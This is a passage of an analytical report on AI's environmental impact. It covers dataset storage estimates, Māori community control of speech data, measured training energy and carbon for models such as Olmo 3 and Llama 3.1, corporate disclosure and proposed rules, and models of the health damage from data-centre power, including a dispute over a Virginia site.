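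For the copies that users keep, they get more than 2 terawatt-hours (TWh), some 2,000 times as much, and equate the emissions to the yearly carbon footprint of 217,000 people. Here they had no measurements of what users do. They assumed that people keep 10 per cent of downloads, for three months each:

energy = 60 kWh × 0.1 × 0.25 years × terabytes downloaded

This comes to 1.5 kWh per terabyte downloaded. The total is proportional to each assumption, so it would fall to about 0.2 TWh if users kept 1 per cent of downloads instead of 10. Wilson and colleagues call their choices conservative and the estimate a lower bound, but in their appendix they describe the same assumptions as "indicative rather than exact".

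The 2 TWh figure is very unlikely to be a lower bound. At 1.5 kWh per terabyte, users would have had to download about 1.3 billion terabytes, or 1.3 zettabytes, of datasets from one website. *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts global end-user internet traffic in 2025 at 8.8 zettabytes, so the downloads would have to equal 15 per cent of that. In August 2024, Hugging Face (2024) reported that the entire Hub, models included, was sending out about 6,000 terabytes a day. At that rate, 1.3 zettabytes would take about 600 years. Traffic has grown since, but even ten times that rate from March 2022 to December 2025 would supply only about a sixteenth of the amount.

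The problem is probably the download count. Wilson and colleagues multiply each download by the full size of the dataset. But according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all file requests from one internet address within five minutes count as one download, even if they fetch only a file's description. Somebody who looks at one file in a ten-terabyte collection is therefore counted as having copied all ten terabytes. Before September 2024, the site counted every call to its Python loading function, so a person who reran a script could add a download each time.

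The figure of 60 kWh also looks high. The Cloud Carbon Footprint project publishes a method for estimating emissions from computing, and its coefficients work out at roughly 6 to 10 kWh per terabyte-year before cooling and other overheads, according to a reply to Elie (2021) in *Using CCF Methodology to calculate footprints by hand*. A laptop whose disk is already running uses hardly any more power to store an extra file.

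Wilson and colleagues leave out the quarter of datasets whose size they could not obtain, and the emissions from making the disks. These omissions lower their estimate, but the effect is small beside an error of a hundredfold or more. If all of the Hub's reported traffic of 6,000 terabytes a day from March 2022 to December 2025 is counted as datasets, and the paper's other assumptions are kept, the users' share comes to about 12 GWh. That figure is also crude, but it suggests that storing public datasets is a minor part of AI's environmental impact.

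### Māori speech data under Māori control

Speakers of a small language can collect their own data and keep control of it, instead of waiting for somebody else's crawler. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has done this for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It is a charity founded in 1990 that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. By 2017 its staff had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. With money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, they set out to build a program that could transcribe the recordings.

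A speech recogniser learns from recordings matched to text. Te Hiku's staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. They needed far more speech, including from children and second-language learners, so they ran a public campaign. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that the finished recogniser is 92 per cent accurate and, citing Time magazine, that it does better than similar attempts by large technology companies.

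Contributors gave their recordings to Te Hiku Media under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the version for its pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is the data's guardian, not its owner in the ordinary commercial sense. It may use the recordings to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori custom and help revive the language. Under the version for its transcription tool, users remain the guardians of what they upload, and Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

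The broadcaster accepts similar limits itself. Radio New Zealand gave it access to archive recordings in 2024 on conditions that included no financial gain, no reuse beyond what the two had agreed, and a review of how well the tools handled dialects and old names, according to RNZ (2024).

Te Hiku has deliberately refused to make its data open. It argues that colonisation left Māori less able than others to profit from anything released to everybody, so that by opening its tools and data, in the words of one version of the licence, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally" (Te Hiku Media). Technology companies have offered to buy the data, and Te Hiku has turned them down. Gazibara, in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, quotes Peter-Lucas Jones, a member of Te Hiku's staff: "And now they want to sell our language back to us as a service."

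The approach gives speakers better tools and a say in how others use their voices. This is closer to what Schlosberg means by recognition than a bigger share of somebody else's dataset would be. But a licence binds the people who get data from Te Hiku, and does much less to restrain a company that gathers Māori speech from the open web. Te Hiku's staff have made this complaint about Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, which they call a case study in colonisation. Te Hiku also describes the licence as a work in progress.

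The terms that keep out large companies also keep out some sympathetic users. A university building a fully open model that handles Māori well would have to publish its training data, and it could not publish these recordings unless Te Hiku agreed. The approach is hard to copy for a community without a radio archive, public grants and a data science firm willing to help.

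## Measurements of energy and carbon, and what companies disclose

Wilson and colleagues' estimate for stored datasets was wrong partly because they had no measurements of what users did. For years, estimates of training, which uses far more electricity than storage, also lacked measurements. A few developers, mostly non-profits, have since metered their own work closely enough to show how much the usual figures leave out.

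### Calculating a model's footprint

The usual method multiplies the power a chip draws by the hours it runs, then scales the result up for everything around the chip. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, used this version for Olmo 3, the fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

energy = GPU power × hours × 1.74 × PUE

carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

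water = energy × (litres per kWh at the data centre + litres per kWh at the power plant)

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the rest of the server and the network. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a data centre draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so it includes cooling. It was 1.2 at the Texas site where the institute trained the models. The local utility emits 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh, and its power plants consume about 1.29 litres of water per kWh. The data centre's closed-loop cooling system evaporates no water.

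An H100 running at 600 watts for an hour uses 0.6 kWh, or about 1.25 kWh once the rest of the site is counted. On the Texas grid, this emits roughly 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide, and it uses 1.6 litres of water. Making the chip adds 0.013 kg of carbon dioxide for each hour of a four-year working life, which is 3 per cent of the total in Texas but would be about a quarter on a very clean grid like Norway's. Nvidia does not publish manufacturing emissions for its chips, so Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) used an estimate from a 2022 study in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*.

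Another weakness is that Meta assumed its chips ran at full power throughout training. The 2025 study logged power more than once a second and found that it varied between about 15 and 85 per cent of the maximum. But that study counted only the GPUs and the data centre's overhead, not the rest of each server, so its totals are too low. The factor of 1.74 is the later correction for this.

Most published figures give emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

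### From "five cars" to Olmo 3

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) made the first widely read estimates of the carbon emitted by training AI models. The estimates ranged from 12 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent for one small training run to 284 tonnes for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs to find a good one. The paper compared the largest figure to the lifetime emissions of five cars, fuel included. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) recounts how one of the researchers tweeted the table, the press picked it up, and "five cars" came to be cited as the emissions from training any AI model.

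Google, which had run the search, recalculated the emissions two years after Strubell and colleagues published their estimate. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) put them at around 3 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Most of the gap arose because Google had run the search on a small stand-in model, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed a full-size one. Google's chips and data centre were also more efficient than the averages used in the earlier estimate. Outsiders had no meter readings to check the assumption against, so the correction had to come from Google.

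Although the "five cars" estimate was corrected, companies have since reported higher emissions for some large models. Google reports about 1,250 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for its Gemma models, more than four times the estimate, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3.1 family, forty times the estimate.

The 2022 study of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, is still unusually broad. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat counted the electricity for training, the power the cluster drew while idle, and the manufacture of the hardware. Training used 520 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 0.52 GWh, and emitted about 30 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Idle power and manufacturing raised the total to about 50 tonnes. GPT-3, which is nearly the same size, is estimated to have used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes in training, about two and a half times the electricity and 18 times the carbon. The carbon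 gap is wider mainly because BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where nuclear plants supply most of the power.

The Allen Institute's publications show how a reported footprint grows when an organisation counts more of its sources. *OLMo* (2024) reports 239 MWh for pre-training its 7-billion-parameter models, and zero carbon emissions for the part that ran on a supercomputer with a renewable supply. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 154 tonnes of carbon emissions for pre-training the next two models. The institute's other 2025 study, published two months later, also counted some smaller models, 813 experimental runs and the manufacture of the chips, and reported 493 tonnes and 2.8 million litres of water.

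Olmo 3 accounted for 4,251 tonnes of carbon emissions, 12.3 GWh of energy and 15.9 million litres of water in total. The final training runs caused only 647 tonnes of the emissions. Experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours, not counting those used to generate synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues attribute this large share to the number of stages in modern training, since each stage needs its own trial and error. Development took 69 per cent of the compute in pre-training and more than 90 per cent in every later stage.

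They also compared the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model with the ordinary one. Post-training the reasoning version used 17 times as much energy, 98 MWh compared with 6 MWh, and nearly all of it went to generating the long practice answers that reinforcement learning requires. The 98 MWh is small next to the 1,515 MWh that went into the base model the two versions share.

The 2025 study found that development emitted about half as much as training, or a third of the two combined. The 2026 paper cites this as half of all compute, so development's share has probably grown faster than the paper suggests. Its estimate of 675 tonnes for synthetic data applies the Texas figures for overhead and grid to Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, so that part of the total is less certain.

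| Model | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (t CO2e) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 520 | 30 | Final training run |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 552 | Final training run |
| Olmo 3 | 1,947 | 647 | Final training runs |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3,500 | 1,354 | Final training run |
| Olmo 3 | 12,300 | 4,251 | Also experiments, synthetic data and, for emissions, chip manufacture |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21,500 | 8,930 | Final training run |

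Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which Denain and Wu estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs took 10 to 23 per cent of research computing budgets at three major AI companies. Olmo 3's 18 per cent falls within that range, which suggests it may be typical of much larger developers, although their research budgets also pay for work unrelated to their next model. Estimating the total for developing a model would probably require multiplying the published figure for its final run by about five.

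### Llama 3.1, and two ways to count carbon

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest version (405 billion parameters), on chips with a maximum power of 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives about 21.5 GWh, the figure people usually quote. Meta reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes, or about 415 grams per kWh.

The same 21.5 GWh would have emitted about 670 tonnes on Norway's grid, at 31 grams per kWh, and about 20,600 tonnes, roughly thirty times as much, on Kosovo's, at 959 grams per kWh.

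The usual energy figure for training Llama 3.1 405B is probably too low. It overstates the GPUs' energy use by assuming they ran at full power, but it also leaves out the rest of the server, and that omission matters more. Olmo 3's base model used about 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour with everything included. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 42 GWh, nearly twice the usual figure, not counting experiments.

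Meta's card gives two carbon totals for the same training run. The location-based total, 8,930 tonnes, is based on the grids that supplied the data centres. The market-based total is zero because Meta counts the power as emission-free, saying it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. For Llama 4, Meta reported a location-based total of 1,999 tonnes and a market-based total of zero.

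A company can lower its market-based emissions in several ways. The cheapest is to buy certificates, each of which represents one MWh that a wind or solar farm has already fed into a grid, perhaps in a different region and at a different time of day from the company's own use. The farm may well have run anyway, and then the purchase changes only the company's reported emissions. A long-term contract adds renewable generation if the developer could not have financed a new wind farm without it. Technology companies sign many long-term contracts. According to IEA (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency, they signed around 40 per cent of all corporate renewable power contracts worldwide in 2025, and data-centre companies' contracts are equivalent to almost half of the sector's current electricity consumption.

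In 2021, Patterson and colleagues reported gross emissions and a stricter net figure, which credited only local carbon-free energy from the same hours in which the data centre was running. Under that rule, a company cannot offset computing done at night in Virginia with solar power generated in the afternoon in Texas. Luccioni and colleagues go further and want governments to require location-based figures, because they think the market-based method lets companies heavily under-report their emissions.

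Location-based accounting answers the question most readers have, which is how much carbon went into the air, but it gives a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm. Publishing both location-based and market-based figures, as Meta does, is reasonable and much better than publishing only a market-based figure of zero. Neither figure measures marginal emissions or shows who breathes the exhaust. Renewable energy certificates also do not cancel emissions from a gas turbine that a company runs on its own site, because the accounting rules class those as direct emissions, not purchased electricity.

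### Energy per prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which Google published in August, covers the use of a model rather than its training. It reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than watching television for nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water. The electricity measurement is thorough because it includes the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines and the data centre's overhead.

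Google's estimate for the median prompt leaves out training, and its water figure leaves out the water used by power plants. At the Texas rate of 1.29 litres per kWh, the plants would add about 0.31 millilitres and more than double the total. Google also reports that the median prompt's carbon footprint fell 44-fold in a year, while its energy use fell 33-fold. The company credits clean energy purchases as well as better software, so the carbon figure is market-based.

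The median energy per prompt is the wrong statistic for estimating Gemini's total energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that reasoning, video and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. If one prompt in a hundred took a thousand times the median and the rest took the median, the average would be about 11 times the median. Google disclosed neither the average nor the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate the total.

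In July 2025, the French developer Mistral used a wider boundary in a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model. Training and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A 400-token answer, about a page of text, produced 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumed 45 millilitres of water, more than 170 times Google's water figure. Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted and from the length of the answer, but it is hard to say how much because Mistral reported emissions, water and materials but not electricity.

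Before these disclosures, the commonly cited figure for a ChatGPT request was 3 watt-hours, "ten times more than a Google search". Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI. Someone multiplied his "10 times" by the 0.3 watt-hours that Google had given for a search in a 2009 blog post. In a sample of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the estimate and only five urged caution. Google's measurement for one of its own prompts is about a twelfth of that estimate. Secrecy about energy can make a company look worse than it is, but it can also leave flattering numbers unchallenged, such as the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. Boston Consulting Group made that claim and repeated it in a report that Google commissioned, and neither version shows the calculation.

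### Which developers disclose

Luccioni and colleagues looked at 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if it released the weights or enough detail for outsiders to make an estimate. No model before 2019 had a direct disclosure. The share of models with one peaked at 10 per cent in 2022, the year BLOOM was released, and then fell as developers turned models into commercial products. By early 2025 most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

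They also weighted the models by use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In May 2025, 84 per cent of the text went through models with no disclosure, 14 per cent through models with indirect disclosure and 2 per cent through models with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's data do not cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the share of all AI use with no disclosure was probably higher.

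*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though 55 of the indicators were new, so the two years are not strictly comparable. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their main model: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, disclosed the energy and water used in their final training runs, and Meta disclosed its carbon figures. Mistral had published a life-cycle analysis of an earlier model, but the index scored the company on Medium 3.

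These scores allow a rough test of the claim that concentration hides environmental impact. Five of the 13 companies are the frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. One of the five disclosed something about the environment, as did two of the other eight. The sample is too small to distinguish these rates, and by this measure the smaller developers disclose about as little as the frontier developers.

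The five frontier developers averaged 9 per cent on the index's wider set of questions about compute, and the other eight averaged 36 per cent, which gives the claim a little more support. Nearly all of the difference comes from IBM and Writer, which both scored 100 per cent; the remaining six averaged 15 per cent. Wan and colleagues also point out that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

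IBM is a large company, so size alone does not explain which companies disclose more. IBM and Writer both build inexpensive models and sell to businesses. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 to 8 million, compared with $500 million for a leading training run. A company that spends so little reveals less to its rivals by publishing its costs. The most complete accounts come from non-profit groups, which sell nothing and which the index does not score.

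Small developers can also stop disclosing their energy use and emissions. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, reported that training its main model used 570 to 760 MWh and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes. It reported neither figure in 2025.

The evidence suggests that more compute would not have enabled outsiders to expose AI's energy use and emissions. They lack meter readings, chip counts and the location of the data centre, and a university with ten thousand GPUs would still not have them. Where developers release a model's weights, researchers have measured its energy use. Luccioni and colleagues found that a thousand queries use from 0.06 watt-hours of GPU energy for a tiny model to 3,426 for Command-R Plus, a large one. Outside researchers cannot run that test on a closed model, whether its developer is large or small.

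Trade secrecy seems to hide the energy use and emissions of commercial AI more than the industry's concentration in a few companies does. Concentration makes the secrecy matter more, though, because one company that doesn't disclose its electricity use can consume more than all the companies that do combined. Even the IEA, which has better access than most, had to infer the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from the company's water figures.

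### How much of the load is AI, and how much is training

According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, just over 1.5 per cent of all electricity and 17 per cent more than the year before. In April 2026 it projected 950 TWh for 2030. Its November outlook raised this to 1,000 TWh and attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total.

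The IEA's growth figures put some limits on AI's share of data-centre electricity consumption. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50 per cent in 2025, while the total for all data centres rose from about 415 to 485 TWh. If AI-focused centres had caused the whole increase, their consumption would have risen from 140 to 210 TWh, or 43 per cent of the total. Their share would be lower if consumption by other data centres also grew, at 34 per cent if it grew by 5 per cent and 22 per cent if it grew by 10.

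Chip counts suggest a similar ceiling. Epoch AI's figures imply that at most 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At Olmo 3's rate of 1.35 kWh an hour each, they would use about 190 TWh over a full year, or 39 per cent of the total. The true figure must be well below that, because far fewer chips were running in January and the newer ones do more work per unit of electricity. A fair guess for 2025 is a quarter to a third of the total for all AI, not only frontier models.

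Training's energy use is harder to separate out. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most companies used more energy running models than training them. In Google's and Meta's own figures from around that time, running models took roughly 60 and 70 per cent respectively. But those figures predate ChatGPT and come from companies whose main AI work was search and advertising. Today's frontier developers spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

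By a rough calculation, published training footprints cover only a small share of data-centre electricity use. The five frontier developers used about 38 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 60 per cent of that went to research, and 10 to 23 per cent of the research compute went to final training runs, those runs would have used 2 to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. If AI used a quarter to a third of data-centre electricity, the runs would have used roughly 0.6 to 1.7 per cent of that electricity. The calculation treats money, chips and electricity as interchangeable and leaves out every other developer. Still, it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for final training runs, which companies report most often, to account for a large part of data-centre electricity use.

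### Disclosure rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the compute used. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must give the documentation to regulators who ask for it, but need not publish it. The Act also exempts free and open-source models unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, so the requirement applies mostly to closed models, whose figures the public may not see.

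In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* is only a bill. Representative Don Beyer introduced it in the House as H.R. 9183 on 8 June 2026, and Senator Edward Markey introduced it in the Senate as S. 4727 the next day. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), AI data centres would have to report their environmental and energy impacts or pay fines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene experts to set measurement standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency would study the impacts and run the reporting system. PolicyRisk's summary mentions a threshold of 50 megawatts of peak capacity and annual public reports on energy, water, emissions and electronic waste.

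The House bill went to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Senate bill went to the Environment and Public Works Committee. The legislation tracker LegiScan (2026) lists six House sponsors, all Democrats. Republicans control both chambers. If this Congress does not pass the legislation by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it, as they have already done once.

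The European law would give officials energy figures for individual models, such as Llama's 21.5 GWh. The American law would make public information about individual buildings, which is what the people living next to them want to know. Neither law would link models to buildings, so a user still could not find out where a particular model ran or what power plant supplied it.

Some governments have settled for voluntary measures in the meantime. In February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which offers guides and tools for measuring a system's footprint. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) argues that ambitious international regulation looks unrealistic for now and that labels and indicators for willing companies are a better option. That may be true, but ten of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not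 volunteer information about their footprints.

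## Models of the harm to health and climate

Researchers estimate the harm from a data centre's electricity use by tracing the electricity to the power plants that generated it, modelling where the wind carries their pollution and who breathes it, and using epidemiological research to estimate the resulting deaths. Three groups have done this for all US data centres, and a fourth for a single site in Virginia. The national estimates for recent years range from 433 to 650 deaths a year and from $6.7 billion to $24.6 billion in damages. Most of the difference between the dollar estimates comes from what each group chose to count.

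### From a megawatt-hour to a death

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) first estimates how much electricity data centres use. It takes the power drawn by the computers at about 2,800 US sites from a commercial database. It then multiplies each figure by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the 8,760 hours in a year, and a load factor of 55 per cent, since sites rarely run at full capacity. The total for 2025 is 251 TWh, between 5 and 6 per cent of US generation.

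Estimates of harm also depend on which power plants' emissions are attributed to a data centre. Muller uses average emissions, which assign the same pollution to every megawatt-hour in a grid region. The alternative is marginal emissions, the additional pollution from plants that generate more power because of the data centre. Suppose a region gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas. The average method treats half of a new data centre's power as nuclear. But if the nuclear plants were already running at full output, gas plants supply all the extra power, and marginal emissions are twice the average. Marginal emissions can also be lower than average, where coal plants run all day and cleaner gas plants meet new demand.

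Power plants emit some fine particles directly. Others form in the air, sometimes hundreds of miles away, when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react with ammonia and other gases. Detailed models simulate this chemistry and the weather that carries the pollution. Simpler models, including COBRA, a screening tool from the EPA, and Muller's AP4, approximate these processes so that an analyst can run many cases with little computing.

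The model then turns the extra pollution in each county into deaths. Muller's formula, applied to each age group, is:

deaths = people × usual death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × extra PM2.5))

Here β comes from long-term studies of pollution and mortality. For very small increases in pollution, the formula is almost a straight line. *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) gives a simple rule: an extra 0.1 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air, sustained all year, causes about 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people, or about seven in a city of a million. A tenth of that increase across ten million people would also cause about seven deaths, because the models assume no safe level. Doctors could not distinguish these deaths from the other heart disease deaths that year.

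Finally, the analyst assigns a dollar value to the deaths. The "value of a statistical life" is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or accept in wages for a small increase, scaled up to one death. Muller uses about $10 million. COBRA appears to use about $14.5 million, judging by the deaths and dollar amounts that Cork and Dominici report. For carbon dioxide, Muller uses a social cost of carbon of $190 per tonne, an estimate of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne.

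### A 100-megawatt data centre, worked through

A data centre that can draw 100 megawatts and averages 67 per cent of that uses about 587,000 MWh a year (100 MW × 0.67 × 8,760 hours).

Muller gives the electricity use and the damage for each leading state, and dividing one by the other gives a rate. In Virginia, $869 million of air-pollution damage over 46.4 million MWh is $18.73 per MWh, and the climate damage is $73.71. Multiplying by 587,000 gives the yearly damage from a site of this size. Here are five states, in millions of 2025 dollars:

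| State | Air pollution | Climate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| Oregon | 5 | 34 | 39 |
| Virginia | 11 | 43 | 54 |
| Ohio | 18 | 58 | 76 |
| Iowa | 24 | 65 | 89 |

If each death is valued at $10 million, the damages in the air-pollution column are equivalent to about one death a year for the Virginia site, between two and three for Iowa, and one every two years or so for Arizona. The Virginia site's electricity would cost about $56 million at the state's average commercial price, so including the damage would nearly double the price.

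The climate estimates depend heavily on the price of carbon. At $50 a tonne, an earlier US government figure that Muller also tries, the estimate for Virginia falls from $43 million to about $11 million. Air-pollution damage varies much more from place to place than climate damage does. Moving the site from Iowa to Arizona would cut its air-pollution damage by more than 80 per cent and its climate damage by about a third.

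### Why the national totals differ

The most widely quoted numbers come from a projection made with COBRA. Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge* reports that a network of more than 800 former EPA employees used it to warn of 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms, 1,300 premature deaths and more than $20 billion in health costs a year by 2028. Those figures assume high growth, with data centres using 580 TWh. With slower growth, data centres use 325 TWh, and the projection gives about 700 deaths and $11.7 billion in health costs.

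The MIT-led study *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates 513 deaths from PM2.5 in 2023 and another 137 from ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

| Estimate | Year | Electricity | What it covers | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA projection | 2023 | 176 TWh | Grid power and on-site generators; particles and ozone; illness and death | 433 | $6.7bn |
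| COBRA projection, high growth | 2028 | 580 TWh | As above | 1,262 | $20.9bn |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 3.8% of US generation | Grid power; deaths from particles and ozone | 650 | – |
| Muller | 2025 | 251 TWh | Grid power; deaths from particles; climate damage | about 460 (implied) | $24.6bn |

Climate damage accounts for most of the gap in dollars. About $20 billion of Muller's $24.6 billion is damage from greenhouse gases, which leaves $4.6 billion for air pollution. That is less than COBRA's $6.7 billion for 2023, although Muller's data centres use over 40 per cent more electricity, partly because COBRA assigns a higher dollar value to each death and also counts ozone, illness and diesel generators.

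The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of epidemiological study. When Muller uses a study that found a stronger link between particles and death, the air-pollution part more than doubles, raising his total to $30.7 billion.

The estimate by Chen and colleagues and the COBRA projection cover the same year and the same two pollutants, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the method. For grid power alone, COBRA gives 401 deaths and Chen and colleagues give 650. According to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*, many earlier studies relied on average grid emissions, whereas the MIT team identified which of more than 10,000 generators respond to data centres' demand in each hour. County burdens in the COBRA projection closely follow those of the power grid as a whole, as one would expect from a method that uses average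 emissions. The two teams also used different air models, so the gap of about 250 deaths cannot be attributed entirely to the use of marginal emissions.

Edwards (2026), in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*, reports the MIT study's finding that data centres account for 3.8 per cent of US generation but 5.3 per cent of the deaths linked to electricity. Each unit of their power is therefore linked to about 40 per cent more deaths than the average unit.

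The choice between average and marginal emissions depends on the question. Average emissions suit questions about shares, such as how much of today's pollution belongs to data centres, while marginal emissions are suited to estimating how many people would have lived longer if the data centres had not been running. Neither method works well over ten years, because steady new demand leads utilities to build plants or reopen old ones. Marginal emissions are the better starting point for deciding whether to approve a new site.

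Some of the uncertainty would disappear if companies published more data. If data centres ran at 75 per cent of capacity instead of 55, Muller's total would rise by $9 billion, and the operators know the actual rate. He also estimates that planned sites would add 210 TWh and $20.8 billion a year if companies build them all.

### The dispute over one site in Virginia

Vantage's data centre at Sterling, in Loudoun County, is the only one in Virginia that generates its own power. Eight gas turbines, with diesel generators as backup, have powered it since April 2024 while it waits for a grid connection. Cork and Dominici, public health researchers at Harvard, studied it through their consulting firm for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a local campaign group.

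They estimate that pollution from the site causes between 3.4 and 6.5 deaths and $53 million to $99 million in damage a year. The range comes from two published relationships between particle pollution and mortality. Ozone would add about $12 million. In an interview for the Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, Michael Cork called the estimate one of the largest for a single facility so far, and attributed its size partly to the dense population around Washington. He and Dominici also estimate that xAI's proposed gas plant near Memphis would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage a year.

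Virginia DEQ, the state regulator, published a rebuttal in April, *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). Its strongest objection is that Cork and Dominici used the most pollution that the permit allows, as they acknowledged, whereas in 2025 the site emitted 69 per cent of its limit for PM2.5 and 47 per cent of its limit for nitrogen oxides. Damage scales roughly with emissions, so the figure for that year is probably between $25 million and $70 million. The regulator also notes that Vantage plans to shut the turbines down once it has a grid connection. This weakens Cork and Dominici's 30-year total of $1.6 billion to $3 billion, which assumes that the turbines keep running.

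The regulator also calls the health estimate at least ten times too high, but this claim is much weaker. It combines the lower emissions with a test at another Virginia power plant, where InMAP, one of the report's two air models, predicted at least five times as much PM2.5 as the regulator's preferred method. The test covered only one location. A bigger problem is that the report used InMAP only for its exposure maps and took its death and dollar figures from COBRA, which has its own air model. The regulator expects COBRA to be even less accurate but did not test it.

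As a rough check, combining InMAP's exposures with the rule of 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people gives five or six deaths a year at the permit limit. This is within COBRA's range, although two simplified models could share the same error. Even if the regulator were right about both the emissions and the factor of five, the site would cause a death every one to three years.

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether such small increases do any harm. The largest increase is 0.137 micrograms per cubic metre, in Sterling, and the average for Loudoun County is 0.034. The federal limit is 9, and every monitor in Northern Virginia read below 7 in 2024. The regulator notes that when the EPA tightened the limit that year, it judged the benefits of going lower too uncertain to justify doing so. Cork and Dominici cite studies of more than 60 million older Americans that found higher death rates even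 below the limit.

Cork replies in Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution* that meeting the federal standard does not rule out health effects. This is correct, and the EPA likewise describes the evidence as a continuum with no clear cutoff. But there is less evidence at low concentrations, and nearly all the deaths in these models depend on that evidence.

Air monitors could not detect an increase of 0.034 because readings vary far more than that from year to year. Loudoun's annual reading fell from 7.4 in 2021 to 6.4, rose to 8.2, and fell back to 6.4, partly because of smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2023. The air got cleaner in the year the turbines started, as the regulator points out, but it would have done so anyway because the smoke had gone.

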